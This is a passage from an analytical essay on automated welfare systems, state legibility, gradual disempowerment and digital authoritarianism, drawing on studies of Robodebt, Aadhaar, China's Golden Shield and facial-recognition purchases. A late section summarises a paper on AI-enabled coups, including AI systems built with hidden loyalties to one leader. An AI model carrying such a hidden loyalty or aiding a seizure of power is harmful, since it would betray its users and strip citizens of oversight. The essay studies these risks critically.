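Australia's welfare agency made a simpler error on a larger scale. It had long compared the income that benefit claimants reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and staff had investigated the differences. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which the government approved in 2015, software instead sent claimants letters asking them to explain the difference. If they did not provide payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

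A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while claiming. Averaging spreads the wages over the whole year, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and is assigned a debt. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and relatively few people moving in and out of work have them.

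The welfare agency's officials proposed the scheme, and ministers approved it mainly for its forecast savings of more than A$1 billion. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2023, the royal commission that investigated Robodebt called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It reported that ministers and officials had gone ahead without resolving the legal problem, which some officials had concealed.

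The government could have corrected the scheme much earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other claimants could not easily learn of them. The government conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato's challenge reached the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

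Robodebt involved deliberate wrongdoing, since some officials hid legal advice, but they did it to protect a savings measure and their own careers, which differs from capture. The scheme still shifted power to the agency, because people had to disprove debts it had never established, even if they had thrown away their old payslips.

### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

The evidence from India is stronger because the state government of Jharkhand let researchers randomise the order in which areas received a new identity check. Poor households there buy subsidised grain from local shops. Shopkeepers could record sales that never happened and sell the grain elsewhere, so the government began to require buyers to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint that a machine checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system.

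Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that corruption fell overall, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Results differed between the two stages they studied. In the randomised stage, which covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, fingerprint checks alone did not noticeably reduce theft. The average household received as much grain as before, but benefits fell by about 10 percent for the nearly one in four households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

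In July 2017 the government began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Theft then fell substantially. But some shopkeepers had already sold grain that their records showed in stock, so their customers also received less. This stage was not randomised, so its estimates depend on comparing trends over time and are less certain than those from the first stage.

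Shopkeepers and beneficiaries complained, and the government suspended the reduced deliveries after about four months. The Netherlands and Australia took far longer to correct their errors. A missing sack of grain is obvious within weeks, and the shopkeepers were organised and had their own reasons to object. But a family that receives an official demand for money may assume for years that the mistake was its own.

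Much of the harm probably came from how officials introduced the system. They could have written off the missing stock and started new accounts, or let shopkeepers serve people whose fingerprint scans failed. An earlier trial by Muralidharan and colleagues in Andhra Pradesh supports this. Biometric payment cards there made wages and pensions arrive faster and reduced theft without reducing access. The government continued to pay many people who had no card.

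### Laws that software can apply

A government can also change the law to suit the machine. In January 2018 all the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since that July ministries have had to assess whether their bills comply. They follow seven principles, which include making rules simple, using the same concepts across government, reusing existing data and allowing cases to be processed automatically. The parties accepted that some decisions still need professional judgement, but asked drafters to use objective criteria where they can.

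A law might offer free transport to pupils who live "unreasonably far" from school, which leaves an official to decide what this means for each family. If the law instead says "more than six kilometres", software can use the address in the population register to calculate the distance and issue a travel pass without an application. But the official can then no longer help a child who lives 5.8 kilometres away across a motorway. Danish ministries are now standardising the rules themselves so that software can apply them, much as clerks once gave villagers surnames so that strangers could read the records.

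Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the wider change in 2002, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials who once dealt with people face to face had first moved to working at screens and then largely stopped deciding individual cases. Their discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code. A programmer who decides how to round an income figure may affect more people with that one choice than a caseworker does in a career, usually without a hearing or a vote.

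Ranchordás (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, adds that a human reviewer often enters the process too late to make much difference. Civil servants with little training or time tend to trust the software's analysis, so they confirm decisions more often than they question them. The Dutch caseworkers, by contrast, did not know the score, but their strict instructions left them little room to treat an honest mistake leniently.

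### Consistency and exclusion

Human discretion also harms people. A 2007 study of American immigration courts found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had an 88 percent chance of success with one judge and a 5 percent chance with another. Ranchordás accepts that automation can reduce such inconsistency and prevent mistakes where a decision needs little judgement. Most citizens also benefit from being able to apply at any hour and get a quick answer. She rejects making exceptions for everyone because this would be impractical and conflict with equal treatment.

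She worries that designers picture a literate, organised citizen who is comfortable online. People who need the state most are less likely to fit this description, and anyone can stop fitting it after a serious illness or a death in the family. Average results hide this problem. In the first stage in Jharkhand, a minister who looked only at the average household would have concluded that fingerprint checks did no harm.

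The two kinds of error also affect governments differently. Stolen grain and overpaid benefits appear in the accounts, where an agency with a savings target will look for them. When a family gives up on a claim, the government pays nothing and may count that as a saving. Agencies can therefore keep tightening their checks without anyone deciding that excluding people is acceptable.

Automation seems most defensible when it establishes something measurable, such as a date of birth, and when people can easily reach someone with the authority to override it. The Andhra Pradesh trial suggests that a government can reduce theft without excluding more people if it keeps paying them while it sorts out their records, although some fraud will continue.

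### Do people withdraw when someone is watching?

People can also respond to a system by avoiding it. When fear of surveillance or punishment stops people from doing something lawful, researchers call this a chilling effect.

The evidence that surveillance changes what people read and say is mixed. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by 20 percent or more after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Other events could have affected interest in those topics, although his comparison articles did not show the same fall. Sören Preibusch examined web searches and browsing over the same period and found little lasting change in how people protected their privacy. In a study published in 2024, Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists, who described censoring themselves and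 finding it harder to trust or organise with others. The interviews show how surveillance can discourage opposition, but they can't establish how many people it affects.

There is better evidence that people avoid services, particularly when one agency's data can reach another. The sociologist Sarah Brayne reported in 2014 that Americans who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They did not similarly avoid religious groups or volunteering, so a general withdrawal from society is unlikely to explain the pattern.

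Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied Secure Communities, a programme that automatically checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against federal immigration records. As it spread across the United States between 2008 and 2013, Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food stamps. Where enforcement had been more intense, they were also less likely to sign up for subsidised health insurance. The government could not deport these citizens, but many lived with relatives it could deport. Alsan and Yang found little response in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, which suggests that people pay attention to where their data may go.

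Families who stay away also disappear from the agency's records. If the agency retrains its models on the remaining claims, it may conclude that these families need less help.

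## Does a state that can read its citizens need them less?

Families who avoid a welfare office keep information from it. People can sometimes bargain by withholding information, as West Germans did when they threatened to boycott their census. Citizens can also withhold their work, taxes and military service. The power to withhold information often goes together with the power to withhold work, taxes or service, but a state may know exactly what its people earn and still depend on their work.

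### What a hidden harvest is worth

Suppose a farm produces 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 60 in a bad one, with equal odds, and the farmer's family needs 30 to live. A ruler who can see the harvest takes everything above 30, which is 70 sacks in a good year and 30 in a bad one, or 50 on average. A ruler who cannot see it has to ask for 30 sacks every year, because the farmer can always claim that the harvest was poor, and sometimes the claim will be true.

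The ruler could demand 70 sacks whatever the harvest and let the family leave when it can't pay. With even odds of a bad harvest each year, the family would make one payment on average before leaving. Unless someone else took over the farm, the ruler would collect an average of 70 sacks in total. By taking a steady 30 a year instead, the ruler would collect more than that by the third year.

Seeing the harvest is therefore worth 20 sacks a year to the ruler, who would give up at most that much to get the information from a council or to pay officials to measure the harvest. The farmer loses the same 20 sacks when the ruler can see the harvest, and so would help only in return for something else, such as a say in which wars the ruler fights. The table assumes that satisfying the council is as bad for the ruler as losing 12 sacks per farm.

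| How the ruler learns about the harvest | Average tax | Cost to the ruler | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| From a council | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| From expensive officials | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| From cheap officials | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The ruler does better to consult the council while officials cost 15 sacks. Once officials cost 5, a ruler who only wants to save money will dismiss the council, and the farmers will lose their say even though they have done nothing differently.

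The value of the information also depends on how much harvests vary. If good years brought 90 sacks and bad years 70, the average would still be 80, but a ruler who could not see the harvest could safely ask for 40. Seeing it would then be worth only 10 sacks.

### Councils and crops

In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue that many societies came to be governed by councils in roughly this way. They tested the idea on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists selected to represent the world's cultures. About 158 of these had the necessary data, and some 60 percent of those had a local or central council.

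Nobody recorded how well rulers in these societies could see the harvest, so the test uses differences in the land's potential crop yields instead. Ahmed and Stasavage's *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* describes calculating these differences among nine small squares of land, each about nine kilometres across at the equator. This measures variation between places, whereas the example has variation between years. But the same reasoning applies if a ruler cannot tell which of two farms yields 100 sacks and which yields 60.

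Where the land was twice as variable, societies were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Where it was ten times as variable, they were about 15 points more likely to have one. These estimates account for region, rainfall, altitude and slope. Using the crops available before 1500 gave a similar result. Comparing only societies with the same main crop lowered the estimate slightly but made it much less certain, so it was no longer statistically significant.

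The link was strong in most of Central and South America and close to zero in Africa and the west of North America. Ahmed and Stasavage expected some difference of this kind because, in their model, hidden output helps people only if they can revolt or leave. This is reasonable, but it makes a weak result in any one region easy to excuse.

Ahmed and Stasavage then looked at societies with full-time officials who were not relatives of the ruler. They report that bureaucracy seemed able to substitute for a council, as in the last row of the table. The result is a correlation at one point in each society's history, so it can't show that officials replaced existing councils. Some rulers may have had officials from the beginning and never needed a council.

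Rulers may also have shared power to encourage investment. A ruler who wants people to invest in land or trade has to convince them that taxes will not rise as soon as the investment pays off, and a council makes this promise easier to believe. *The Origins of Political Institutions* compares this explanation with the one about hidden output. The difference matters here because a ruler who could see everything people produced would still have to convince them that taxes would not rise after they invested.

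### Does it matter which came first?

Ahmed and Stasavage expect councils to come and go as information changes. They say councils might disappear if, for example, technology makes production easier to observe. Stasavage has since argued that the result depends on whether representation or bureaucracy develops first.

An episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape compared medieval China with medieval Europe. Trade and cities grew rapidly in both, somewhat earlier in China. Chinese emperors already had officials who could tax the new wealth, so the growth strengthened them. European kings had hardly any officials, and the growing towns largely governed themselves. A king who wanted money for a war had to invite the towns to send representatives and bargain with them. When European states built large bureaucracies much later, assemblies already existed that could help control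 them.

According to tradition, the Muslim community chose the first few caliphs by consultation. But the Arab armies had conquered the Sasanian Empire, whose tax officials knew what people grew and how good their soil was. The conquerors kept this bureaucracy, and rule soon became hereditary. Stasavage attributes the change to the bureaucracy and not to Islam.

He thinks bureaucracy does a great deal of good, and he doesn't conclude that democracies should avoid it. His argument is more reassuring for countries that had parliaments before databases than for countries where a ruler acquires the databases first. But it relies on a few very large cases that also differed in many other ways, and statistical studies disagree. Jacob Hariri found in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (2012) that places where states developed early tend to be less democratic today. Ahmed and Stasavage found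 no sign that earlier political integration had helped or hindered democracy, though countries whose early societies had councils now place somewhat tighter limits on their leaders.

The harvest example also fits a modern democracy poorly. Employers report wages and banks report interest, so the tax office already knows about most income. Yet Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues found that states which extended the right to vote tended to know more about their people. That would be very hard to explain if citizens' power came only from what they could hide.

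### What people can withhold

Now suppose the ruler sees every harvest, but the farmers can act together and refuse to plant. Without them the ruler gets nothing, so they can bargain for a large share of the average harvest of 80 sacks. Then someone invents a machine that can grow the same crops, at a yearly cost in sacks. The farmers can no longer keep more than the machine would cost, because if they demanded more, the ruler would do better to replace them.

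| Yearly cost of the machine | What the ruler would get from it | The most a farmer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 |

In the last row the farmer cannot bargain for the 30 sacks the family needs. The ruler can see the harvest perfectly in every row, so better information does not cause the decline.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because institutions have always needed human labour and judgement. This need may matter more than voting. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions can drift away from what people want even when every AI system does exactly what its owner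 asks.

One account of the state starts with taxes. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and give them some say in how they are governed. If most income came from AI systems, the government would gain more by looking after data centres and the companies that own them.

The possible loss of revenue from workers is large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income:

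maximum labour tax = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of income for over a century, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5, an invented figure, the maximum is 46 percent of national income. It falls to 18 percent if capital's share is 80 percent, and to 5 percent if it is 95 percent.

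Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost money with a tax on what people pay for AI services. This would not by itself restore workers' leverage, but because final customers would pay the tax, the government would still depend on people having money to spend.

### Soldiers, judges and rival states

A government also needs people to enforce its decisions. It cannot mistreat the families of its soldiers and police too badly, because the forces might turn against it or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated forces to weaken both restraints, and better surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. A government would then have less to fear from its own people, even if nobody had seized power.

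They also argue that if AI systems took over from people much of the work of writing laws, interpreting them and deciding how strictly to apply them, the law could become so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to understand it. Denmark's digital-ready legislation currently pushes the other way, toward simple rules.

Governments could refuse to automate, but Kulveit and colleagues think a country that relied on people for its defence and administration would fall behind one that did not. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This argument relies on selection among states, but states now seldom disappear, so selection would have to work mainly through governments copying one another for fear of falling behind.

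The economy and culture are thought to make these pressures harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win rules that let them replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, which gives the state economic power over them.

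Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between these systems as indifferent to human values. If so, the same links can also carry corrections, since voters can regulate companies and a change in public opinion can end a profitable practice. Whether the links make matters worse depends on the claim that nearly everyone has a short-term reason to rely more on AI. That is plausible for businesses competing on cost, but less so for politicians whose voters are losing their jobs.

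### What legibility adds

This argument depends mainly on the replacement of people and only secondarily on surveillance. A government that still needed its workers would have to keep them alive, skilled and reasonably willing, even if it read all their messages. If it could do without them, it would have little reason to listen to them, even if it knew nothing about them.

A state's ability to read its citizens matters most while their work has been only partly replaced. A strike needs organisers, and software that links messages, payments and locations can find them before enough people have joined for the strike to succeed. Governments have also relied on most people paying their taxes more or less voluntarily. Where employers and banks report every payment, a tax office depends much less on taxpayers' honesty or goodwill, though it still needs people to earn wages it can tax.

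In government offices, software that reads citizens' files also replaces the clerks who read them. In this limited sense, a state that can read its citizens by machine needs fewer of them to work for it. A clerk might have objected, warned a journalist or quietly lost a form.

Being needed is not enough to protect people, however. In Mindscape, Stasavage describes colonial North America, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce. The colonies offered free white men the vote partly to attract them, and settlers who disliked their rulers could move away. Landowners needed enslaved Africans just as much, but used force to stop them from leaving and gave them no rights. People gain power from their work only if they can withhold it, so surveillance that makes refusal harder can weaken workers even when no machine can replace them.

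The reverse objection is that some people have power although the state hardly needs them. Pensioners do not usually work or serve in armies, yet parties in rich democracies compete hard for their votes. Elections can evidently protect people with little economic leverage. A defender of the disempowerment argument could answer that pensioners share these elections with millions of workers, who expect to retire and would resist losing the vote themselves. There is no modern democracy in which almost everyone lives like a pensioner, so neither side has a direct test.

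### What oil states can tell us

The nearest comparison is with "rentier states", whose income comes mainly from outside the domestic economy, for example from oil. A government with oil can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens.

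Irwin and colleagues are plainly wrong to list Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. This matters because a state that no longer needed its people might still treat them quite well for as long as its rulers wanted to.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Many early studies compared countries with and without oil, but such comparisons may wrongly attribute autocracy to oil in countries that had autocratic rulers for centuries before drilling began. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, therefore followed countries over long periods to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. In an earlier version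 of the paper, Haber and Menaldo (2009) reported that greater dependence on resources was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800. In the version published in Comparative Political Studies, they accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find that oil has had a strong harmful effect on democratic transitions since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies used to take most of the profits, and that oil money helped the governments of many oil-producing countries resist democracy only after they took control of it in the 1970s.

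Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, while acknowledging gaps and puzzles. On balance, the evidence since 1980 supports the rentier theory for countries that are already autocracies, but gives much less support to the idea that oil revenue destroys established democracies. Norway was democratic before it found oil and has remained so, as one would expect from Stasavage's argument about sequence.

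The comparison with oil understates in one way, and overstates in another, how far AI could free a state from needing its people. Oil money pays for soldiers and officials but does not replace them, so oil states have never been as independent of people as an automated state might be. But a government can seize an oil field, while AI companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes. Most governments would also be taxing foreign companies, so they might resemble oil producers before the 1970s, whose wealth went abroad. They would still need whatever revenue they could collect from their own people.

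### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would accept disempowerment passively. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they treat society as an onlooker. People interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it, often before it has had its full effect. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development.

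He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who later destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than hand-weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, predict global and permanent disempowerment.

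The reversals described earlier support him. Protest changed West Germany's census and helped to stop Britain's digital identity scheme. But a strike gives workers leverage only while someone needs their work. When writers went on strike in 2023, the studios could not yet replace them. The Luddites and Swing rioters had little lasting success. If AI steadily reduces what people can withhold, resistance will become less effective the longer people wait.

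Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would undermine each attempt. They also describe a milder outcome in which crime falls, services improve and elections continue, while citizens lose influence over what the government does. People are less likely to riot over that than over losing their jobs. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His criticism therefore weakens the idea of a smooth, universal decline more than the claim that there is pressure in that direction.

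Another disagreement is about how quickly AI will change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of social change more than the technology's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A ministry that buys a capable system still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

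The disempowerment argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities, so a slow transition would not refute it. A slow transition would, however, give people more elections in which to respond. The corrections to American surveillance described earlier took about a decade, so a 40-year transition would leave time for several, while a five-year one might leave time for none. Kapoor and colleagues also regard existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, which is a reason to use the extra time to reform them.

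### Evidence and conjecture

The steps of the argument have very different support.

| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Hidden output encourages rulers to consult people | A modest correlation across societies, with a plausible model |
| Officials can take the place of councils | A correlation and a few long histories |
| Income from outside the population helps autocrats stay in power | Disputed before the 1970s, fairly strong since about 1980 |
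| Such income weakens established democracies | Little evidence |
| AI will replace most workers, soldiers and officials | A forecast |
| Competition will force every state to follow | Conjecture, though states do copy one another |
| People will be unable to stop or reverse the change | Conjecture |

The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* shares the worry about lost leverage but concedes that heavy investment in AI does not show that workers have become economically irrelevant. Some of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be better evidence. These include labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of new laws, and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

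Labour's share of income is the easiest of these to follow because statisticians already publish it. But it could mislead, since a government might replace many of its clerks and police officers while wages in the rest of the economy held up. These workers are a small part of the workforce, but a government would notice their refusal first.

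## How strong is the case for deliberate authoritarian capture?

A ruler might replace clerks and police officers because they can refuse orders. This motive is central to the rival account, capture, in which identifiable people who want power make the decisive changes and use citizens' machine-readable records as a tool. Its defenders can accept that most offices collect data to save money or catch fraud, but reply that such data may sit in files for decades without reducing anyone's freedom, as the Dutch population register did until an occupier gave the orders. Capture can also explain, more easily than the other accounts, why changes would build in one direction, because a ruler who fears losing power will keep pushing that way, while unrelated local choices might cancel out.

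### Protests and facial recognition in China

If rulers buy surveillance to stay in power, purchases should follow threats to their rule. Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In 2018, for example, a city police force in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

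The timing of the purchases fits deliberate capture. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level between province and county) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded after that quarter.

A third factor, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both protests and purchases, so the researchers also used the weather to help predict unrest. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, thunder, rain and wind helped to determine whether a given city had any. There is no obvious reason for the weather to affect police contracts months later. Unrest that the weather helped to predict was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

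The systems also seem to have reduced later protest. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without them would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues measured how much more unrest each prefecture had when the weather favoured it. One standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts weakened this effect by about a quarter, and by more than half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

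A year after buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a state needing fewer people to enforce its decisions.

The companies gained too. Within two years of its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, some for commercial customers. This was an increase of almost 49 percent. Its chance of starting to export tripled. The researchers think that access to government data, such as street video, helped companies improve their software. They conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

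### Fewer services, more arrests

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, expects rulers who gain better information about their citizens to use more targeted repression and spend less on the general public. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people can still keep most of them from protesting by improving services for everyone. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, they become easier to arrest.

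The test case for deliberate authoritarian capture is the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that the central government began funding in 2001. Its first stage connected local population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a ticket to take a complaint to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

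About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed afterwards in the counties of each group.

| Yearly spending per county | Change relative to late finishers |
|---|---|
| Public security | +29 million yuan |
| Welfare | −31 million yuan |
| Agriculture | −10 million yuan |
| Education | No clear change |

Welfare spending still grew in the early counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. Their security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than in the other counties, depending on the method. These figures cover only two years after the first stage, and police chiefs who finished a national project early may also have been good at getting funding. When Xu compared counties whose security spending had previously followed the same path, the difference was 6.9 percent.

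The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Pilot counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others, a large difference given that the average county detained only 0.13. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

This is the closest modern counterpart to the earlier example of a ruler who dismisses the council once officials become cheap. The motives of the people who made the decisions are less clear. The ministry spread its pilots fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. Xu also points out that county leaders' careers depend on keeping order, so many of them may have been thinking about promotion more than the Communist Party's survival. But the Party made promotion depend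 on order, so its intention shaped what local officials did whether or not they shared it.

### A contest between police and opponents

Phones and social media help people to organise as well as helping governments to watch them. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use a mathematical model to work out which effect wins. A government decides how hard to try to stop an opposition group before it can organise, and the group decides how hard to try to mobilise people. In a simple version, r is the chance that prevention works and p is the chance that a group which escapes it brings the government down:

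chance that the government falls = (1 − r) × p

Let t be the level of technology. Prevention costs the government r²/2t. Suppose mobilising costs the group p²/2t, so better technology lowers both costs. If each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, then r = t × p and p = t × (1 − r). Solving these equations gives the following results.

| Technology, t | Prevention, r | Opposition effort, p | Chance that the government falls |
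|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |

Prevention rises in every row, because it gets easier and because the government has to expect more opposition. Opponents also do more at first, but by the last row the police stop so many attempts early that trying is less worthwhile. The government is in most danger at a middling level of technology.

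In the general model, preventive repression always increases with technology, even if the technology helps only the opposition. The risk to the government can rise or fall. Dragu and Lupu warn that counting violence can be a misleading way to measure human rights, because police will shoot fewer protesters if repression prevents protests from starting.

The model leaves out anger at repression. In the model, more repression can only discourage the opposition group, but in practice police who arrest the wrong people may create new opponents. Writers who think digital surveillance secures autocrats and those who think it endangers them disagree mainly about how often this happens.

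### Could a small group seize power with AI?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more radical argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others, such as soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. If AI could do this work, a handful of people might be able to seize power without them. The paper identifies three conditions that would make such a takeover more likely. The right-hand column gives an assessment of how far each one depends on legibility.

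| Condition | Does it depend on readable citizens? |
|---|---|
| AI systems that replace soldiers and officials are loyal to one leader | Hardly at all |
| Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then use | No |
| A few people have exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy | Partly, because strategy and persuasion work better with data about people |

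A general with sole control of a drone force does not need a population register to surround parliament. Machine-readable data on citizens would matter more to an elected leader who was gradually removing checks on their power and wanted to know which judges, officers and journalists would resist. It would also matter after a coup, when the new rulers had to find the people organising strikes against them.

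The historical part of this argument is sound, since coups often fail when soldiers refuse to join them. The rest is a forecast about AI systems that can replace most of an army or a civil service. The argument is mainly a warning about who controls AI, and a country could follow every data protection rule and still be exposed to authoritarian capture.

### What a ruler still cannot know

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that software can find future opponents in a whole population. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more opponents but also many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one misses real threats. Opponents are rare, so finding them is like finding rare benefit cheats. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will also flag about 10,000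 innocent people.

They overstate this limit when they call it mathematical and say that better AI cannot remove it. Some errors will always remain, but a ruler could greatly reduce their number by combining independent sources, as a benefits office can with a second check. A dictator may also tolerate 10,000 false alarms if each leads only to a visit from a local officer.

AI software is good at finding people the police already suspect, but much worse at picking out unknown future opponents. The Moscow metro's cameras, for example, identified Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019. The Chinese results are consistent with this, because facial recognition and watch lists mostly help police find particular people.

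Rulers also depend on people who have reasons to mislead them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials who hide incidents when the capital demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. Citizens use coded language, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal. A model trained on the resulting records will learn from these deceptions, and its precise scores may make a ruler more confident than a rumour would.

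States have often used legibility to get around informants like these, as when the Spanish Crown used mercury sales to check what silver refiners declared. Cameras could likewise help a capital check on mayors it distrusts, but in China the local police usually buy and run them. The security contracts in *AI-tocracy* went to 1,095 companies, and provinces and cities signed many of them separately. Vincent Brussee's *Social Credit* (2023) describes China's social credit system as a collection of local and departmental schemes, not the single score for every citizen that foreign reports often described. The government set up a National Data Administration in 2023, partly because its departments and regions share data poorly.

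This fragmentation limits the central government more than it protects local activists. County police can stop a petitioner with only their own watch list and an alert from the railway, and the Golden Shield linked these two long before most other Chinese records were linked.

The end of China's strict pandemic controls in 2022 is the main case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with red codes could not travel or, in some cases, leave home. Errors and arbitrary quarantines built up resentment, protests spread to several cities that November, and the government lifted most restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a cycle in which rulers tighten a threshold until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosen it. The case shows that surveillance could not prevent a protest with very wide support, although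 the police tracked down some of the protesters afterwards. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because people were mainly angry about lockdowns and the health code was not designed to find dissidents.

Iran is a harder test for the case for deliberate capture. The government installed cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet many women went on breaking it, and in January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with the cameras, it still needed men willing to shoot, which is why the possibility of automated soldiers matters so much to the coup argument.

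Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from evidence in China that people who feel watched comply more with everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect a similar decline once people see the systems fail. Less fear would not help someone the police are already looking for.

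### Do democracies that buy surveillance decline?

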